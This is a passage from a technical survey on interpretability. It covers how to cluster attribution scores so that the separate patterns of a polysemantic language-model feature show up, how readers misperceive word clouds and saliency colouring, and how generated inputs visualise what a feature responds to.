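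These findings also apply to token lists made from weights alone, since the input score of a token is a virtual weight from the token to the feature. One feature in the small model was strongly active only at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, not from tokens, and the line break was far down the list. Attention activated the feature in code, and its most effective weights, which were negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, kept it from activating at the wrong tokens. A cloud of its highest-weighted tokens would have missed the line break.

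## Separating the patterns mixed in one summary

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts. In 600 of them it responds to cooking instructions, in 380 to election results, and in the last 20 to "no" and "refund" together. If every text adds 1 to the score of each word that matters in it, "oven" can reach 600 and "ballot" 380, while "no" and "refund" get 20 each. A single word cloud of these scores is misleading, even though each score is correct. A reader may look for a theme that connects ovens with ballots. "No" and "refund" will be tiny or missing, and even if they appear, the cloud doesn't show that this pattern requires both words.

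Splitting the texts into groups and drawing a cloud for each could recover all three patterns, but it wouldn't prove that the feature is polysemantic in the strictest sense. Under the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a neuron is polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. Separate clouds for cooking and elections are evidence of the strong activations. To test the effect on behaviour, researchers have to switch the feature off in each group of texts.

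### Clustering texts by their most salient words

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, sort the texts before pooling any scores. They worked with BERT classifiers and scored tokens by gradient norm, the method that had done best at finding planted shortcuts in BERT. Each text then becomes a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. With $t_i$ as the token at position $i$ and $s_i$ as its score, the entry for word $v$ is

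$$r_v = \max_{i:\, t_i = v} s_i,$$

or zero if the word doesn't occur. They keep the five largest entries, set the others to zero and scale the vector to length 1, so that texts can be compared even if their scores differ in size. In "no refund, no reply", suppose the two uses of "no" score 0.2 and 0.3, "refund" scores 0.6 and "reply" 0.1. The entries are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which become 0.44, 0.88 and 0.15 after scaling.

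The k-means algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. Each cluster of texts then gets its own word cloud, in which a word's size is its average entry across the cluster's vectors.

To test this, Ebert and colleagues planted a rule in a set of film-review sentences. They took a quarter of the sentences and inserted one of the words COMMON, CLASS_0 and CLASS_1 into each, without changing any labels. Then they added a batch, a quarter the size of the original set, in which each sentence contained COMMON and either CLASS_0 or CLASS_1, which determined the label. For example, "Worth the effort to watch" became a negative example once it contained COMMON and CLASS_0. BERT learned the rule and got every such test sentence right.

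The model assigned some of the test sentences to class 0, and 227 of those followed the planted rule. Grouping the class 0 sentences into three clusters put all 227, and no other sentences, in one cluster, so that cluster's precision and recall were both 1.00.

Under the same rule, pooling hides which words were paired. Suppose 100 sentences contain COMMON and CLASS_0, another 100 contain COMMON and CLASS_1, and each planted word scores 1. The summed scores are 200 for COMMON and 100 for each class word. COMMON is therefore the largest word in the cloud, even though it occurs equally often in both classes and had no effect on the label when it was the only planted word. Averaging over occurrences gives all three words a score of 1, which doesn't reveal the pairs either. But the two kinds of sentence have different vectors, which are $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ if no other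 word matters. The distance between these vectors is 1, and sentences of the same kind are at distance 0, so k-means can easily separate the sentences into a cloud for each pair.

Even then, a cloud with COMMON and CLASS_0 side by side doesn't show that both words are necessary, because a cluster in which half the texts contain one word and half contain the other could produce the same cloud. Reporting the share of texts that contain both words helps, as does removing one word at a time and checking whether the activation persists.

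### Ratings hidden in film reviews

Real patterns are less tidy. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews from the website IMDb that a BERT classifier had judged negative and divided them into five clusters:

| Share of reviews | Words with the highest average scores |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
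| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

The smallest cluster consists of reviews that state a rating, such as "3 / 10". The classifier can use the rating to label these reviews without relying on the rest of the text. Other researchers had already found this shortcut by reading reviews one by one. A word cloud pooled over all the reviews could easily have failed to show it. If "10" had an average score of 0.5 in this cluster and zero everywhere else, its overall average would be 0.025.

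A search for typical rating phrases found 245 such reviews among the 2,500. The next table shows the cluster with the highest precision for each of several ways of turning a text into a vector.

| Vector for each text | Planted rule: precision | Planted rule: recall | Ratings: precision | Ratings: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient words, gradient norm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Embeddings of those words, weighted by score | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
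| Salient words, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Words weighted by association with the class | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Average embedding of all words | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| BERT's own vector for the text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

Reviews with ratings make up 9.8 per cent of the sample, so a precision of 0.12 or 0.13 is hardly better than picking reviews at random. The association measure fails because "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so it isn't strongly associated with either. BERT's own vector worked perfectly on the planted rule, but in a long review it reflects everything else in the text as well as the rating.

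Changing the attribution method can prevent clustering from separating the patterns. When integrated gradients supplied the token scores, the ratings cluster disappeared, even though the clustering method was the same. Integrated gradients still gave a recall of 0.85 on the planted rule, so a method that works on an easy artificial pattern can fail on a real one.

Even the best method missed half of the reviews with ratings. Most of the missed reviews had at most one digit among their five most salient words and were scattered over the other clusters. Some of these misses may not be errors, because the search phrases only show that a review contains a rating, and the classifier may have relied on "terrible" instead. The gradient norm may also have given low scores to digits that mattered.

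The vectors don't record word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have identical vectors if their words had the same scores. Ebert and colleagues add that the method can't find patterns that depend on a text's length or a word's position. They tested it only on predicted classes, but it can be adapted to a hidden feature by scoring the tokens for the feature's activation instead.

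### Starting from a word or a single text

Clustering can also show how a word's meaning depends on the words that appear with it. Ebert and colleagues trained another classifier to detect toxic comments by Wikipedia editors and looked at the 487 test comments containing "gay", a word that often causes harmless comments to be classified as toxic. Some clusters of non-toxic comments also had "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" among their most salient words. A word cloud pooled over all the comments would have shown "gay" as a large word for toxicity, without the contexts in which the classifier treats it as neutral.

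Another cluster contained comments that all began with "redirect talk:". These software-generated comments made up more than 1 per cent of the test set. The classifier apparently used the opening as a strong sign that a comment was harmless.

For a single puzzling text, the nearest neighbours among the vectors may be more useful than a full set of clusters. For example, the classifier labelled one harmless comment toxic. The comment ended with the letters "ck", and its neighbours contained swear words that people had broken up with punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate token. The neighbours suggested a reason for 22 of 28 surprising errors, compared with 20 for the association measure and only 6 for BERT's own vector. Judging what counts as a reason is subjective, and Ebert and colleagues caution that the difference between 22 and 20 may not be meaningful.

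Pooling is still good enough when a classifier's prediction depends on single words. For the same classifier, the researchers averaged the vectors of all toxic training comments and took the ten highest-scoring words, mostly insults. Inserting one of these words into a harmless comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average. Words chosen by association with the toxic class raised it by 0.31, and identity terms such as "muslim" and "lesbian" raised it by 0.06. Masking the pooled words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, more than masking either of the other two sets.

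### Groups that are known in advance

Clustering is unnecessary when the texts already fall into natural categories. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that predict whether the customer in a service chat is a person or a language model. They grouped phrases by dialogue act, the purpose of part of an utterance, such as stating the number of travellers or asking for a hotel in a certain area, and pooled attribution scores separately for each act.

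For one request about a trip, the word clouds for its dialogue acts showed that language models tend to add questions such as "any options?" when they state what they need, while people state their needs directly and may mention "my wife" or "friends". The global cloud showed influential phrases from the whole dataset, which were less related to the request.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of summary by AOPC, the drop in the classifier's confidence when the listed words are removed. Grouping by act gave larger drops for both datasets, both classes and both aggregation functions. Part of the advantage probably arises because they build a list for each utterance from the top words of the acts it contains, and such a list is more likely than a fixed global one to include words that occur in the utterance. In a survey, 69 per cent of 52 responses were in favour of their explanations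 over plain attribution scores, but the explanations also contained sentences in ordinary English, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the clouds.

They preserve some word combinations by using phrases instead of single words, but overlapping phrases then fill up the cloud. If "forward", "looking forward" and "looking forward to it!" all score highly, they drop "looking forward". They also join phrases that overlap by at least two tokens, so "I'm looking forward to" and "looking forward to it!" become one phrase. This saves space, but a joined phrase may never have occurred in any text.

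For a feature of a general language model, the groups could be languages, types of document, or prose and computer code. These groups have clear names, but they don't help separate the feature's patterns if those patterns occur in the same group. This would happen if the feature responded to both recipes and election reports, and both came from the same newspaper.

### Keeping a few explanations instead of averaging all of them

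Averaging can also produce a summary that fits none of the texts. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, avoid this by keeping a few local explanations and discarding the rest. Their local explanations are small models, such as weighted sums of a few inputs, each fitted around one data item. If one of these also predicts the original model's output for a hundred other items, the explanations fitted to those items can be discarded.

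Let $g_i$ be explanation $i$, $\hat{y}_j$ the original model's output for item $x_j$, $\ell$ the prediction error and $\varepsilon$ the largest error the researcher will accept. The coverage of a selection $S$ is the share of the $n$ items for which at least one selected explanation is good enough:

$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\, \#\left\{ j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), \hat{y}_j) \le \varepsilon \right\}.$$

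A simple greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage the most. Suppose explanation A works for texts 1 to 6 out of ten, B for texts 5 to 9 and C for texts 7 to 10. The algorithm picks A first, then C, which adds four texts. B covers more texts than C in total but would add only three. The algorithm always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best coverage possible with the same number of explanations, and in the experiments it came close to the best. Other versions of the method minimise the average error, or balance error against coverage.

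On twelve datasets, the improvement generally levelled off after about five explanations, and five were often about as accurate as the full set of 500. These datasets were tables of measurements, not raw texts, so the number five may not apply to language. LIME's linear models would work directly, but LRP scores wouldn't, because they divide up one activation and make no prediction for another text.

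Maximising coverage can also miss a rare pattern. For the feature with ovens, ballots and refunds, a cooking explanation could add up to 0.60 to the coverage and an election explanation up to 0.38, but the refund explanation adds only 0.02. If the first cooking explanation fails on 30 of the recipes, the method will select a second one that covers them before it selects the refund explanation.

### Several descriptions for one feature

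*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) moves from classifiers to hidden features, and describes each group in writing instead of drawing a cloud. For each feature, it collects 1,000 excerpts of web text from the top 1 per cent by average activation. A language model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. Another language model then reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and describes what the excerpts have in common.

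One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, was previously labeled "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To test a description, the researchers generate texts that fit it and compare how strongly the feature activates on these texts and on control texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the feature more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance level.

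| Features | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | One description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SAE features, GPT-2 small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features, Gemma Scope | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions has an advantage over a single description. When the researchers gave the GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The true descriptions scored 0.85, so they do contain real information, but the gain from PRISM is closer to 0.20, the margin over mismatched descriptions, than to 0.35, the margin over chance. For SAE features, there is little sign that five descriptions are better than one.

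PRISM may also cluster excerpts by their subject instead of by what the feature responded to. An excerpt can be up to 512 tokens long, and its vector represents the subject of the whole excerpt, even if the feature responded to only one word in it. A feature for dates could therefore get separate clusters for sport, cooking and politics. Ebert and colleagues had a similar problem with whole-text vectors on the film reviews. Clustering by salient words is safer here because texts that share no relevant words are less likely to end up together.

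*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups descriptions instead of texts. A language model first writes broad explanations of a neuron's strongest activations, then splits them into single conditions. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups similar conditions and determines the number of groups itself. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had 4.5 to 5.5 groups on average, depending on the layer, and those in two smaller models had 2.2 to 2.5.

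After grouping, the system rewrites each description several times and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations. This raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 over unrefined descriptions of the same groups, so it is evidence that rewriting helps but doesn't show whether splitting does.

The splitting can go wrong, as one worked example shows. A neuron's first explanations mentioned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", the symbol "#", and faulty code. The final six descriptions include three overlapping ones about "#" or the start of a comment in code, but none about calculation. HDBSCAN can leave out items that don't fit into a dense group, which may be why the calculation pattern is missing.

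### Drawing the connections between words

A graph can keep the combinations of tokens that a word cloud loses. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues make one for each SAE feature, using the 30 tokens that occur most often near strong activations. They draw a line between two tokens if both appear in the same short window at least three times, and weight the line by that count. For the planted rule, such a graph would connect COMMON to CLASS_0 and to CLASS_1 but not connect the two class words to each other, so the pairs would be visible even without clustering the texts.

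Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues used the graphs to find groups of similar features. They compared 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 small and divided them into ten clusters. To evaluate the clusters, they labelled each feature as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, according to the characters in its top tokens. They then measured purity, the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster.

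| Basis for comparing features | Overall purity |
|---|---|
| Counts of top tokens | 0.854 |
| Token graphs | 0.760 |
| SAE decoder directions | 0.754 |

Plain token counts did best, but the test favours them because the labels come from the top tokens. The graphs' purity of 0.760 is barely higher than it would be if every cluster were mostly symbolic. Purity would then equal the share of symbolic features, which the result for decoder directions suggests is about 0.754. Nine of the graphs' ten clusters were mostly symbolic, and in the one alphabetic cluster only 51.6 per cent of the features had the matching label.

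The comparison also uses how often tokens occur together, not which tokens they are, so two features with entirely different vocabularies can look alike if their graphs have a similar shape. All the texts came from templates written for the experiment. The graphs are therefore more promising as pictures of single features than as a way to organise a dictionary, though Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues didn't test whether they help readers understand a feature better.

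### Choosing the number of groups

K-means always returns the number of clusters the user specifies, even when a feature has only one pattern. PRISM sets this number to five and leaves the effect of other choices to future work. HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, but it does require a minimum cluster size, which Liu and colleagues set to two.

Asking for too many groups is usually better than asking for too few, because a reader can merge two similar clouds but can't recover a pattern that was never separated. When Ebert and colleagues asked for 20 clusters of film reviews instead of five, the best ratings cluster still had a precision of 0.98, and recall fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. With embeddings of the salient words, recall fell from 0.53 to 0.22, so the effect of extra clusters depends on the kind of vector.

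Similar summaries are the clearest sign of over-splitting. In the five film-review clusters, the 6 per cent group and one of the 8 per cent groups share four of their five top words. They are probably the same pattern, divided by whether "awful" was among the salient words. PRISM measures this for descriptions by turning them into vectors $d_1, \dots, d_5$ and averaging the cosine similarity over all ten pairs:

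$$\frac{1}{10} \sum_{a<b} \frac{d_a \cdot d_b}{\lVert d_a \rVert\, \lVert d_b \rVert}.$$

A high average similarity between a feature's descriptions suggests that the feature responds to a single pattern. One feature's descriptions mentioned units of time for almost every cluster, and a person who labelled the same clusters without seeing the descriptions wrote "time measurements" just as consistently. That person was a co-author and looked at only six features, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Five vague descriptions would also have a high average similarity, whatever the feature responds to.

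Nested descriptions are another sign. For one neuron, Liu and colleagues list the token "Rolla" (the name of an American town), towns known for an institution, and towns of any kind. These could easily be one pattern described at three levels of generality. To find out, one could check whether the neuron responds to towns without a known institution, and how strongly compared with "Rolla".

For a feature's word clouds, a workable approach is to:

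1. Cluster the texts by their salient words into five, ten and twenty groups, and look for groups that appear each time.
2. Merge groups that share most of their top words, unless the feature responds to them at clearly different strengths.
3. Repeat the clustering with a new sample of texts, and be suspicious of groups that don't return.
4. Show each group's share of the texts next to its cloud, and keep a small group if its pattern is consistent.
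5. Write new texts for each group and check that they activate the feature.

The last step guards against groups whose theme comes only from the corpus, as in the BERT illusion.

### How much sparse autoencoders help

Choosing better features, such as those from SAEs, could make much of this work unnecessary. SAEs are designed to undo superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a model stores more patterns than it has neurons by spreading each pattern over several of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can occur in the same layer, possibly because the most important or frequent patterns get their own neurons.

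SAEs seem to separate these patterns in part. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features. For 82 per cent of the features they sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE had not simply copied clear neurons.

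Among the features PRISM tested, the descriptions of a single feature were most alike for the SAE features from Gemma Scope, which would normally mean that each has one meaning. But those descriptions also had the lowest scores, worse than chance on average, so they may be alike because they are all uninformative. PRISM also picks excerpts by their average activation over hundreds of tokens, which could be a poor way to study features that are active on only a few. *SAGE* (2025) also treats polysemantic SAE features as a practical problem, and tests several explanations for each feature instead of accepting the first.

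A feature with a single meaning can still depend on a combination of words. The feature that leads a model to output "Austin" depends on both "Dallas" and "capital", and no SAE can make either word sufficient on its own. If the texts also mention Houston and San Antonio, "capital" will be the largest word in the pooled cloud, for the same reason that COMMON was.

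## Drawing the summary so that it is read correctly

In an ordinary word cloud, only the font size represents the score. A layout program puts the words wherever they fit, so a word's position, its neighbours and sometimes its orientation have no meaning. Colour can also show something, such as whether a score is positive or negative, but it is arbitrary in Wordle, the online tool that made word clouds popular.

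Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues describe a survey of 4,306 Wordle users in *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs*. Roughly half didn't understand what font size meant, and a significant portion thought the colours had a meaning. Most respondents used Wordle for fun, on texts they already knew well. A caption can explain what font size means, but readers who know this can still misjudge the sizes.

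### Font height and printed area

Popular designs such as Wordle typically use a linear mapping from scores to font sizes, according to Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017), in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*. Suppose that a word's height is proportional to its score $s$. Its width is roughly proportional to its height times its number of letters $n$, so its printed area is

$$A \propto n s^2.$$

Doubling the score quadruples the area. At equal scores, a twelve-letter word covers about four times the area of a three-letter word.

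A common correction makes the height proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, which gives $A \propto n s$. Doubling the score now doubles the area, but a twelve-letter word still has four times the area of a three-letter word with the same score. The table shows both scales, with areas in arbitrary units, for an invented feature that is active in emails from customers who can't get their money back.

| Word | Letters | Score | Area, height follows score | Area, height follows square root |
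|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 3 | 8 | 192 | 24 |
| "refund" | 6 | 6 | 216 | 36 |
| "disappointed" | 12 | 4 | 192 | 48 |
| "thanks" | 6 | −6 | not drawn | not drawn |

On the first scale, "not" and "disappointed" cover the same area, although "not" has twice the score. Taking the square root of the scores makes the mismatch worse, because "disappointed" then covers twice the area of "not". On the first scale, area grew with the square of the score, which partly offset the difference in word length.

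Dividing by the number of letters as well, so that the height is proportional to $\sqrt{s/n}$, would make each word's area proportional to its score. But "not" would then be 2.8 times as tall as "disappointed", and anyone comparing heights would overestimate the difference in their scores. No choice of font size makes both height and area proportional to score when words differ in length.

It's also worth checking whether the aggregation function already takes a square root, as LIME's does. If the drawing software took another, the two roots together would shrink a ratio of 100 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

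### Height or area?

The best scale depends on what readers compare. In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, Alexander, Chang and colleagues tested this with 301 people in 12 online experiments. In most of them, participants saw a word cloud with two highlighted words and clicked on the one in the larger font.

One experiment used random strings of five or eight letters, in fonts of 20 to 22 pixels. When both strings had the same font size, the 31 participants chose the longer one as the larger font 59 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. When the sizes differed, they made more mistakes if the shorter string had the larger font. Even so, average accuracy in the word-length experiments was consistently near or above 90 per cent, with font sizes only a few pixels apart.

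Letters that extend above or below the rest, like "h" and "g", had a stronger effect. When two strings had the same font size, participants chose the one with such letters over one with only letters like "a" and "c" 67 per cent of the time. In the worst cases, accuracy was not much better than chance. Such extreme pairs are rare in English, though, because only about 3 per cent of the 25,859 words in the researchers' list have no such letters.

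The bias towards longer words seems to come from their width. Participants were biased when two eight-letter words had different widths, but not when two words of equal width differed by three letters.

They weren't simply judging area either, since increasing the larger font by one more pixel restored very high accuracy but hardly changed the difference in area. A reader would therefore probably see that "not" has a larger font than "disappointed" on either scale in the table.

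Readers' accuracy stopped improving once the font sizes differed by 20 to 25 per cent. To produce that difference, scores have to differ by the same 20 to 25 per cent if font height is proportional to the score, but by 44 to 56 per cent if it is proportional to the square root of the score. This is an argument against using the square root when readers need to rank words.

These results are probably close to the best that readers can do, because the participants had read a tutorial on the difference between font size and area and knew which two words to compare. Accuracy was lower when 19 people had to find the biggest word in a whole cloud, especially if four other words were almost as large, but it stayed above 50 per cent in every condition.

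Alexander and colleagues also removed the bias by putting each word in a coloured box whose size depended only on the font size, with padding around the shorter words. Accuracy was then above 90 per cent even for the most difficult pairs. They admit that the result is less attractive than a normal cloud.

### Getting the gist

People usually look at a word cloud for a general impression rather than to compare two words. Rivadeneira and colleagues studied this in two 2007 experiments, which Felix and colleagues summarize. In the first, people looked at a cloud for 20 seconds and then listed the words they remembered. They remembered large words more often. In the second, people looked at one of four designs for 30 seconds and described its topics. A simple list worked better than the three designs with varying font sizes.

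Rivadeneira and colleagues nevertheless concluded that word clouds are useful for a high-level understanding of data. Alexander and Gleicher later found some support for this view. They asked people to name the topic of a set of words from news articles, and found no difference between word clouds and lists sorted by frequency. Clouds may therefore be good enough for conveying the gist, but there is little evidence that they are better than lists.

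Felix, Franconeri and Bertini ran four studies and found that the best design depended on the task. According to Hearst and colleagues' summary of the results, plain lists were best for extracting the main concepts, and varying font sizes could help people find particular words. Bars, or words arranged in rows and columns, were likely to work better than font size for judging values.

A word cloud is much harder to read when it mixes several themes than when it groups the words by theme. Hearst and colleagues made pictures of 25 words, five for each of five categories. For example, the words for "restaurant" were "menu", "waiter", "dishes", "tablecloth" and "bill". In the first experiment, 57 people had 15 seconds per picture to name as many categories as they could. They named an average of 1.37 fewer categories when a Wordle layout mixed the words than when each category had its own column.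 The difference was 1.03 with a single font size and 1.71 with several.

An eye-tracking study with ten people suggests why. With columns, their eyes moved between words of the same category more than twice as often as between words of different categories. With Wordle, their eyes moved within a category only about a quarter as often as between categories. Of the people who answered, 93 per cent preferred columns for the task and 83 per cent found them more pleasing to look at.

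Giving each category its own colour improved the Wordle layout, but the layout was still worse than coloured columns. In a third experiment, words grouped by both colour and position did nearly as well as groups separated by white space.

This supports drawing a separate cloud or column for each pattern that a polysemantic feature responds to. But the researchers grouped the words by hand and chose categories that were easy to tell apart. They note that people find automatically generated clusters harder to understand. The first experiment also used random font sizes, so it doesn't show whether meaningful sizes would have helped.

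### Misreading scores shown in a text

Another option is to leave the words in their sentences and colour them by attribution score, but readers misjudge these scores too. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 review sentences each. Every word had a red background, darker for a higher score, and participants rated how important one of the words had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so any pattern in the ratings that didn't follow the colours had to come from the readers or the display.

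Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But several other things also mattered:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may come from the larger coloured area behind longer words.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, apparently because participants mixed up what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them.
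- A word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence had darker colours, even if its own colour was the same.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

A second study, in which 25 German speakers rated words for a fact-checking task, also found effects of word length, sentence length and order of presentation, as well as higher ratings for words in capitals. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length, order, capitals and grammatical role on Wikipedia texts, with both random scores and scores from SHAP, another attribution method. It also found that neighbouring words influence how people read a word's score. In a word cloud, the neighbours are there by chance, so a similar effect could make the same word seem more important in one layout than in another.

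In a third study, 60 people saw scores from integrated gradients, sometimes as colours and sometimes as bars above the words. Bars removed the effect of word length because every word had a bar of the same width, but most of the other effects remained, including the tendency to judge a score relative to the rest of the sentence. Schuff and colleagues also tried correcting the colours for the expected bias. That removed the effect of order, but word length then distorted people's judgments in a different way.

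Word sizes are especially likely to mislead when readers compare the clouds of two features. Most software makes the highest-scoring word in each cloud equally large, so a feature whose top score is 0.1 looks as responsive as one whose top score is 10. Printing the top score under each cloud helps, as does using the same scale for both.

### Tokens that don't look like words

A language model's tokens often don't match the words a reader expects. Many models treat a space as part of the token that follows it, so "refund" at the start of a line and "refund" after a space are different tokens. Capitals and plurals create more variants. That is probably why "Python" and "python" each appeared twice in the earlier feature list.

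In the refund example, suppose the score of 6 for "refund" is the sum of the scores of four forms: 2.5 for the form with a leading space, 0.5 for the form without it, 1 for "Refund" and 2 for "refunds". A cloud of separate tokens would draw each of them smaller than "disappointed", which scores 4. Adding them up puts "refund" back in second place. If the scores are averages instead of sums, each form has to be weighted by its number of occurrences.

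Merging can also hide what a feature responds to. If a feature is active only on capitalised words, a summary that combines "Refund" with "refund" won't show this. It is safer to compare the forms first and keep them separate if the feature responds to them very differently.

Paraphrases are harder to merge. *Word Clouds as Common Voices* (2025) points out that counting tokens is unreliable for conversations because people often express the same idea in different words. *Without the Clutter of Unimportant Words* presents a method that groups similar terms and shows phrases instead of single words. People rated its clouds above those of other automatic methods, but that doesn't mean they read them more accurately.

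When a word is split into several tokens, the way to combine their scores depends on the kind of score. If "disappointed" consists of the tokens "disappoint" and "ed", with attribution scores of 3.5 and 0.5, their sum of 4.0 is a reasonable score for the whole word. Adding activations would favour words with many tokens, so the highest activation is a better choice. A feature may be active only on the last token, once the model has processed the whole word. The cloud should then show "disappointed" with "ed" marked, because "ed" alone would suggest a feature for the past tense.

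As with the toy reviews, removing stop words would delete "not", which is the highest-scoring word here. Punctuation can disappear even without a filter, because a comma is small at any font size and a line break prints nothing. Readers may also discount visible punctuation. One participant in Schuff and colleagues' study rated a full stop only 3 out of 7, although it was marked in red, because they saw no reason for it to matter. Writing out "comma" or "line break" in a cloud at least makes the token visible.

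Negative scores need their own colour or a second cloud, since a font can't have a negative size. If there are two clouds, they should share a scale. Otherwise, a word with a score of −0.5 could look as important as "not" with a score of 8.

### The same scores in other displays

The best display for the refund feature depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Reading task | Suitable display |
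|---|---|
| Get a quick impression of one theme | Short list or word cloud |
| Recognise several themes | Separate columns or clouds |
| Compare scores and judge how certain they are | Ranked bars with intervals |
| See which words have to occur together | Phrases in context |
| Follow a word's influence through the network | Layered word view |

Ranked bars can show uncertainty, which font size can't. Suppose repeated random samples of emails give intervals of 7 to 9 for "not", 5 to 7 for "refund" and 1 to 7 for "disappointed". The bars would show that "disappointed" could easily move ahead of "refund" in a new sample. The bar for "thanks" would be on the other side of zero, with an interval of −7 to −5. Felix and colleagues describe a search-interface study by Hoeber and colleagues in which people decided faster with bars sorted by frequency and liked them best.

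But the bars still show "not" and "refund" as separate causes. Phrases in context could show that the activation is 9 for "will not refund my order", 0 for "refund arrived, thanks" and 0 for "not in a hurry". The feature appears to need both words. A few phrases can't show how common each pattern is, so the summary should also give the share of texts with each pattern next to the phrases.

The layered word view comes from DeepNLPVis, a tool for text classifiers that Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) present in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*. It measures a word's contribution at each layer by adding random noise to the word's internal representation and recording how much the prediction changes. The font size then depends on

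$$\text{importance}(w) = \log(\text{tf}(w) + 1) \times \text{contribution}(w),$$

where $\text{tf}(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs and the contribution is its average over the texts. In the earlier example with "the", "refund" and "mouths", using the share of important occurrences as the contribution gives 0.15, 2.36 and 0.69, so "refund" comes first.

Position has meaning in this cloud, unlike in a normal one. The layers run from left to right, and words with larger contributions are higher up. Colour shows which class a word supports, and small pie charts show how often the most important words support each class. In one example, the model put a news story containing "google" and "ipo" in the science and technology class instead of business because it associated "google" with technology. Size alone would show that "google" mattered, but not which class it supported.

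For a hidden feature, the same view could use the feature's activation instead of the prediction and stop at the feature's layer. For example, "not" might be near the top in the first layers and then drop while "refund" stays high. This could mean that the network has combined the negation with "refund", which a single cloud can't show. To check this, the reader could open the tool's context view, which groups texts where a word appears in similar contexts. For "like", it separates phrases such as "if you like", which are mostly positive, from other uses.

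Li and colleagues tried the tool in case studies with two experts, which is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments on bars and columns. The layered view also takes more effort to learn. It makes most sense when a feature's simpler summaries leave open a specific question about how the network combines words.

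## Generating inputs that excite a feature

Feature visualisation can find triggers that are missing from the corpus because it constructs a new input that activates the feature strongly. The method began with image models, and researchers have since adapted it to text.

### Starting from noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with an image of random noise. They calculate how the feature's activation $f$ would change if each pixel changed slightly, then alter all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. In its simplest form, one step is

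$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x f(x),$$

where $x$ is the image and $\eta$ the size of the step. The images in their article took 2,560 steps.

The method can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, which is an advantage over searching a collection of photos. The top photos for a feature that detects aeroplane wings would probably also contain sky, which a generated image can leave out.

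Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the feature but doesn't occur in real photos. Olah and colleagues reduce the noise by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the feature after these changes are strengthened. Using a second model that has learned what photos look like also reduces the noise. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the second model.

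A single generated image can also show just one of the things a feature responds to. For one neuron, the first image suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which made fur texture a better guess. Real photos that activated the neuron supported this guess, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Images generated for another neuron showed cats, foxes and cars, so that neuron was probably polysemantic.

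### From single features to whole layers

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) combined generated images with statistics from a large photo collection. They ran a million photos through the image classifier InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each photo. They used an algorithm to place similar activations near each other on a flat map. Then they divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image for each average. A cell's size can also show how many activations it contains.

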